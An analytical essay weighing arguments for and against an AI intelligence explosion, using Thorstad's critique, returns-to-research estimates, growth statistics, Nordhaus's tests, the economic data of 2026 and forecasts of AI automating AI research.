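The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most careful case against the intelligence explosion. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, takes the hypothesis to be that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate, and will keep doing so until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants that machines may reach roughly human intelligence. What he doubts is the sustained acceleration after that, for five reasons:

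- A claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s.
- A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process.
- Resources and the laws of physics impose limits.
- Intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

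Thorstad then argues that the hypothesis's leading defenders have not met this burden. The philosopher David Chalmers, who sets out Good's argument in *The Singularity*, supposes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing, who was somewhat more able than the average person, designed a computer, and the average person did not. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high over many rounds of improvement.

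Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a more detailed model, in which the rate of improvement is design effort divided by the difficulty of improving further. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumes that difficulty falls as intelligence rises. He cites Moore's law as support, arguing that capacity doubled about every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But Thorstad is right that the effort was not constant. Keeping chips improving at the same pace took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

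His fifth reason is weaker. He cites chess, where exponentially more computing power brought only steady gains in Elo rating. But the Elo scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so steady gains in rating mean exponential growth in the odds. Intelligence has no natural unit, and whether it grows slowly depends partly on how we measure it. Thorstad invited his opponents to produce a measure that does grow exponentially, and one now exists. The nonprofit METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. For the leading models, that length has doubled every four to seven months on software and research tasks. Computing power was growing exponentially too, so this doesn't show that task length rises in proportion to computing power.

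### Replies, and what they depend on

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson answer the sceptics in *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper they posted in 2025. They separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which they find much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk on the same criticisms, similarly concedes that the most extreme take-offs are highly improbable, but says self-improvement could still change what AI can do enough, in a short time, to matter for safety. I think the weaker version is the sensible one to defend, though it gives up much of what made the predicted change sound like a singularity.

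Commenters on the paper questioned its mathematical assumption that doubling computing power is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. One objected that copies of a single AI are identical, whereas each new human researcher brings different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini replied with an imaginary engineer called Ava. A laboratory that hires more humans has to settle for less talented people as it grows, whereas every copy of Ava is as good as the original and can retrain in something new. The commenter answered that the copies would also share Ava's blind spots, so a company staffed by them would be a "groupthink factory". Both points seem right, but they have opposite effects on how much a thousand copies would add, so that amount would have to be measured.

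The more basic reply to Thorstad is that progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, if each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires. Economists measure this with the returns to research, which is the number of times a technology doubles when the total research put into it doubles once. Suppose AI does all the research on its own software, using a fixed stock of chips. If returns are above 1, doubling the total research more than doubles the software's efficiency, so the same chips can do more than twice as much research and progress speeds up. If returns are below 1, progress slows down.

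Evidence that ideas get harder to find is not enough to rule out an explosion, as Thorstad's own example shows. Between 1971 and 2014, chips doubled in capacity about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. That is a return of about five doublings of capacity per doubling of research effort, despite the steep fall in productivity per researcher. This doesn't mean chip progress was about to explode, because faster chips could not do the research or build the factories.

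The estimates for AI software are much closer to 1. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the evidence as compatible with hyperbolic growth in software but not conclusive.

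The newest estimate is by Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research institute. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), he points out that AI has to improve in two ways. It must become able to do more kinds of research task, or the tasks that still need people will slow the rest, and it must do more work per chip, or a fixed number of chips won't be able to do enough of the work. For an explosion, returns have to exceed 1 on both. He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49 percent of his simulations.

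That interval covers very different futures. The table assumes that AI already does all the research, that extra researchers never duplicate one another's work, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| Returns to research | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings after ten years | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 233% | 3 | never |
| 1 | 100% | 10 | never |
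| 1.07 | 96% | 13 | 23 years |
| 2.52 | 66% | no limit | 3 years |

At Tadepalli's central estimate, the first decade would look much like ordinary exponential progress. His model also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments. A shortage of either could stop an explosion that the model allows, while a growing supply of chips would make one more likely. As Ord notes of similar models, a rise in efficiency gives us more AI labour, not necessarily more intelligent AI. Even a return well above 1 would therefore not show that AI will develop the godlike minds Thorstad argues against.

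Even a perfect record of English incomes since 1250 would not show how much more efficient AI software becomes when the research on it doubles. Living standards rose through coal, trade, schooling, capital and invention together, and the inventors were human. When a richer economy produced more inventors, each one took some 20 years to raise.

The Industrial Revolution therefore bears on only the first of Thorstad's five reasons. Because it is a precedent for a large and lasting acceleration, a forecast of another needs less extraordinary evidence than it otherwise would. Whether machines can drive the next acceleration by improving themselves is a separate question, and measurement could reduce most of the uncertainty about it. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion never happens when efficiency progress is in the slowest fifth of its range, but happens 85 percent of the time when it is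 in the fastest fifth.

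## Would people notice such a break, and do the figures of 2026 show one?

People would notice within a year or two if growth jumped to 10 or 30 percent, but a rise of one percentage point could take decades to confirm. The economic figures of 2026 show no large jump. AI research does seem to have sped up in at least one company, but any effect on output would come later.

### How long a rise in growth takes to show

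Recessions, recoveries and wars make growth vary from year to year. Suppose yearly growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, meaning that it typically lands about that far from its long-run average. The average over n years then has a standard error of 2/√n points, which measures how far chance alone is likely to move it. Statisticians usually take a rise seriously once it is at least two standard errors. A rise of d points reaches that size after

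(4 / d)² years.

| Growth rises from 2 percent to | Years until the rise equals two standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2.3 percent | 178 |
| 3 percent | 16 |
| 4 percent | 4 |
| 10 percent | less than 1 |

In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, growth reaches about 2.3 percent in 2040. Nobody could tell that apart from ordinary growth by looking at output.

Even 16 years is optimistic for a rise to 3 percent. After 16 years, the measured average is as likely to fall below the threshold of two standard errors as above it, so people would have only an even chance of detecting the rise. They would need 36 years for a five in six chance. The formula also assumes that people know the old average exactly and that good and bad years come at random, but bad years often come together. After a jump to 10 percent, growth would be four standard deviations above the old average, so one year's figures would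 almost certainly show it. But an economy can also grow very fast for a year after a deep recession, so careful people would wait for a second year.

### Recognising the Industrial Revolution

British income per person grew no faster between 1766 and 1820 than between 1700 and 1766, so even perfect figures for those years would not have revealed the Industrial Revolution. Growth then rose from 0.26 to 1.1 percent a year. Because growth varied by 2 percentage points from year to year, a rise of that size would take 23 years to reach two standard errors, or until about 1843. Governments didn't compile regular national accounts until the 1930s, so nobody could have done this calculation at the time. But people could see the mills and railways, and Friedrich Engels was writing about an "industrial revolution" by 1845.

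Total output gave an earlier but ambiguous signal. In DeLong's series, world output grew by 0.12 percent a year in the first half of the seventeenth century and by 0.40 percent in the second half. Someone with those figures in 1700 might have suspected a new era, but could also reasonably have expected growth to slow again, as it had after reaching 0.47 percent in the early fourteenth century.

Figures for single countries were clearer than world totals, because new kinds of growth start in a few places and have little effect on the totals at first. By Maddison's estimates, the population of what is now the United Kingdom and Ireland grew by 0.14 percent a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39 percent a year from 1500 to 1700. Spain's population growth hardly changed between the same periods, rising from 0.11 to 0.13 percent a year.

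Some of the largest changes in world history came before output had visibly accelerated. By 1700 European powers ruled much of the Americas and the Philippines and dominated the oceans, but world income per person began to rise quickly only in the nineteenth century. The Spanish conqueror Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztec empire in just two years. These conquests relied on ships, guns, local allies and disease rather than factories, so they are only a loose analogy for AI, but they show that power can change hands long before average incomes rise.

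AI's effect on output could also come late. The first system to match a skilled professional might cost $10,000 an hour to run, which is too much for ordinary office work but not for an army or an AI company. Firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, and bottlenecks limit the gains. If AI companies kept improving their systems in the meantime, economic growth could rise from 3 percent to 300 percent without staying near 30 percent for long.

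Paul Christiano has described a slower take-off, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Output would grow by about 19 percent a year over those four years, which would give everyone a clear warning. The British case suggests that the warning might come late, so people who want to spot a break early should also watch its causes.

### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus designed a set of tests for this purpose in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). He asks when cheaper computing could make the whole economy accelerate. As in the argument about weak links, the answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, here between information and the other inputs to production. Growth without limit is possible only if this elasticity is above 1.

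In one simulation, the number of workers stays fixed, capital improves by 10 percent a year and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1.25. After about 70 years, growth is too fast to fit on the simulation's chart. It passes 20 percent a year, the level that Nordhaus counts as a singularity, at about the time when capital's share of income passes 80 percent. Workers get a tiny part of total income, but their wages still grow by 200 percent a year in year 80 because machines in the model replace workers easily but never perfectly.

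An economy on this path should show several signs before growth explodes. Nordhaus looked for six of them in American data, most of it ending between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Newer evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous, close to 1 | Most estimates are below 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | No |
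| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, reaching 80 percent in about 2100 | Yes, judging by the falling share of employees |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No | Data-centre building pushes in this direction |
| Information capital is a growing part of all capital | Yes, but the threshold is over 100 years away | Data-centre building pushes in this direction |
| Productivity is surging in industries that use information technology | No | No surge in the economy as a whole |

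The last test addresses the complaint that statistics miss the value of digital products. If computers were making other industries far more productive than the figures for computers suggest, the improvement should appear in those industries' output.

*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, counts four of the six predictions as rejected. That count is slightly too high for the 2017 version, in which three fail and the elasticity result is ambiguous. Nordhaus also found that consumers were shifting their spending slightly away from the goods whose prices fall fastest, which lowers growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

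The signs are well chosen, but the dates are much less reliable. Nordhaus gets them by extending past trends, a method he calls primitive, although the changes should speed up under his own model. He also sees no reason for the elasticity to stay constant. AI that can do a wider range of work could raise it, and no one could predict that from old data.

### The economic figures of 2026

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). This is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Growth during the quarter itself was about 1.1 percent. If yearly growth varies by 2 points, annual rates for separate quarters vary by about 4, so 4.3 percent is an ordinary result for an economy that grows 2 percent a year on average. The 4.3 percent figure also includes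 population growth.

Output per hour is a better guide to living standards. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that it was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, which is at the low end of the growth rates of the past two years. If annual growth in output per hour also has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, this figure is almost four standard deviations below the growth expected after a jump to 10 percent, but it is compatible with a rise from 2 to 3 percent.

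Total factor productivity measures how efficiently an economy turns labour and capital into output. The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026) reports that it has grown 1.11 percent a year since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, compared with a historical average of 1.23 percent. These figures are adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. Over the four quarters to the end of 2025, growth was only 0.32 percent. On this evidence, productivity growth still does not pass Nordhaus's test, though the figures end before the AI agents of 2026 could have had much effect.

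The share of income that goes to employees has fallen, which is the direction Nordhaus's model predicts. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The year is on track to be the first since records began in 1929 in which they make up less than half.

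The decline started long before AI could do much office work, so AI is not the obvious cause. Nordhaus found that capital's share rose by almost half a percentage point a year from 2000, and noted that some analysts attribute much of the increase to housing and faulty measurement. The 50.4 percent that employees don't receive also includes taxes and the earnings of self-employed people, so only part of it is income from capital. Even if all of it were income from capital and it kept growing at the pace Nordhaus measured, it would not reach his 80 percent threshold until about 2089.

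### Building AI and using it

Axios attributes the strong third quarter partly to consumer spending and business investment in the AI build-out. That investment can raise growth before AI makes anyone more productive, because GDP includes a data centre when a company builds it, whether or not its computers turn out to be useful.

Suppose an economy produces goods and services worth 1,000 a year, including new data centres worth 10. If companies build data centres worth 20 the next year and everything else stays the same, output grows by 1 percent. If they spend 20 again the year after, data centres add nothing to growth. To add roughly another 1 percent, companies would have to spend 30. The effect is smaller when the chips come from abroad, because statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP.

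A gain from using AI continues after construction ends. For example, an accountant with good software can handle more clients in the same hours. Such a gain should raise output per hour. It should also raise total factor productivity, unless it comes only from giving workers more equipment. Neither measure shows anything unusual yet.

Expectations alone can also raise growth. The St. Louis Fed economists Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Serdar Ozkan modelled an economy in which people come to expect much higher productivity in a year. Households start spending some of the money they expect to earn, and firms invest to prepare. Output and inflation both rise although productivity hasn't changed. If the improvement then arrives, inflation falls and investment stays strong. If it doesn't, output growth and investment drop abruptly while inflation stays high. We would therefore see a year of rapid growth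 and heavy investment before either a real AI boom or a disappointment.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most direct evidence on the cause comes from inside AI companies. METR, which also measures how long a task AI can complete, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined computing power, staffing, employee surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. It is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI.

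The central estimate is 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Lorica reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. There was no comparison group that worked without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

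AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's work, because all the estimates show a speedup, but its size is very uncertain. AI may also be improving more slowly on the messier work that makes up most jobs than on tasks with clear answers.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures something different, namely how often agents finish the research tasks that staff give them without anyone stepping in.

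| Time the task would take a person | Completed in March 2026 | Completed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The Rundown AI cautions that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the improvement may come from people learning what to delegate. Success also varies widely by task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

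Each OpenAI researcher's agents now run for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, eleven times as much as before. But in interviews, staff complained about the agents' poor research judgment and "AI slop". When they discussed the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, they credited people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights about training. If agents keep contributing such ideas, they will be doing the part of research that people have found hardest to delegate.

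In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these data to argue against forecasts of an imminent take-off. He compares the length of task that leading models should complete 80 percent of the time, judging by benchmarks, with the length they manage inside companies. The benchmark estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate from OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate from Google's (about 9 minutes).

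A gap that large is good evidence that benchmark results don't carry over directly to daily work. But the 80 percent standard makes the gap look especially large. OpenAI's agents succeed nearly half the time on tasks of two to four hours, and a researcher who can check the results quickly may gain a lot from that. Naam's comparison also uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

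Google DeepMind has given two accounts of its own progress. In October it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal index of AI capability had risen steadily, and the company credited its new model's unusually good score to more computing power and investment. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (29 November).

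Both accounts could be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI might be doing a large part of the work while overall progress stays at its usual pace, just as electricity and computers may have kept economic growth at 2 percent. The October report deserves more weight because it is based on measurements, while the later remark comes from an interview.

### Two sets of forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. For a time, events seemed to lag behind the scenario. Two members of the group, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75 percent.

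Their expected dates have shifted a good deal. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term marks the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes.

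The November forecast changed far more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call METR's report the biggest reason for the change. METR estimated a pace about 1.9 times normal. Lifland and colleagues attribute 80 percent of the extra 0.9 to AI, which gives an AI-driven pace of about 1.7 times normal. Under their most aggressive earlier model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance. That pace also puts the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

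The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The institute surveyed AI experts and people with an unusually good record of prediction, known as superforecasters.

| Who forecast, and when | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027 |
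| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 |
| Experts, April and May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 |
| Superforecasters, April and May 2026 | The same | Median 2047 |

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much, and the institute's dates assume that the milestone comes this century. The AI Futures Project's date for roughly even odds of AI beating top experts is about twenty years earlier than the panel's median date for AI beating the 90th percentile of a profession. Beating top experts is harder, so the different definitions can't explain the gap. The panel answered before METR's findings came out, which may explain a little of it.

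The AI Futures Project was right to take a surprising measurement seriously, but its new dates depend heavily on one estimate from one company. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, the same calculation gives an AI-driven pace of only about 1.3. The project's forecasters have other methods that give 2027 or 2028, including extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated. Those trends are short, however. On Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and Claude supplied some of the ratings used in that index.

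Neither group is forecasting GDP here. A company could replace its researchers with AI in 2027 while national output still grew by about 2 percent that year, so ordinary growth figures would not prove the AI Futures Project wrong. Its forecast for AI researchers is much easier to test, by checking whether AI companies still need their human researchers at the end of 2027.
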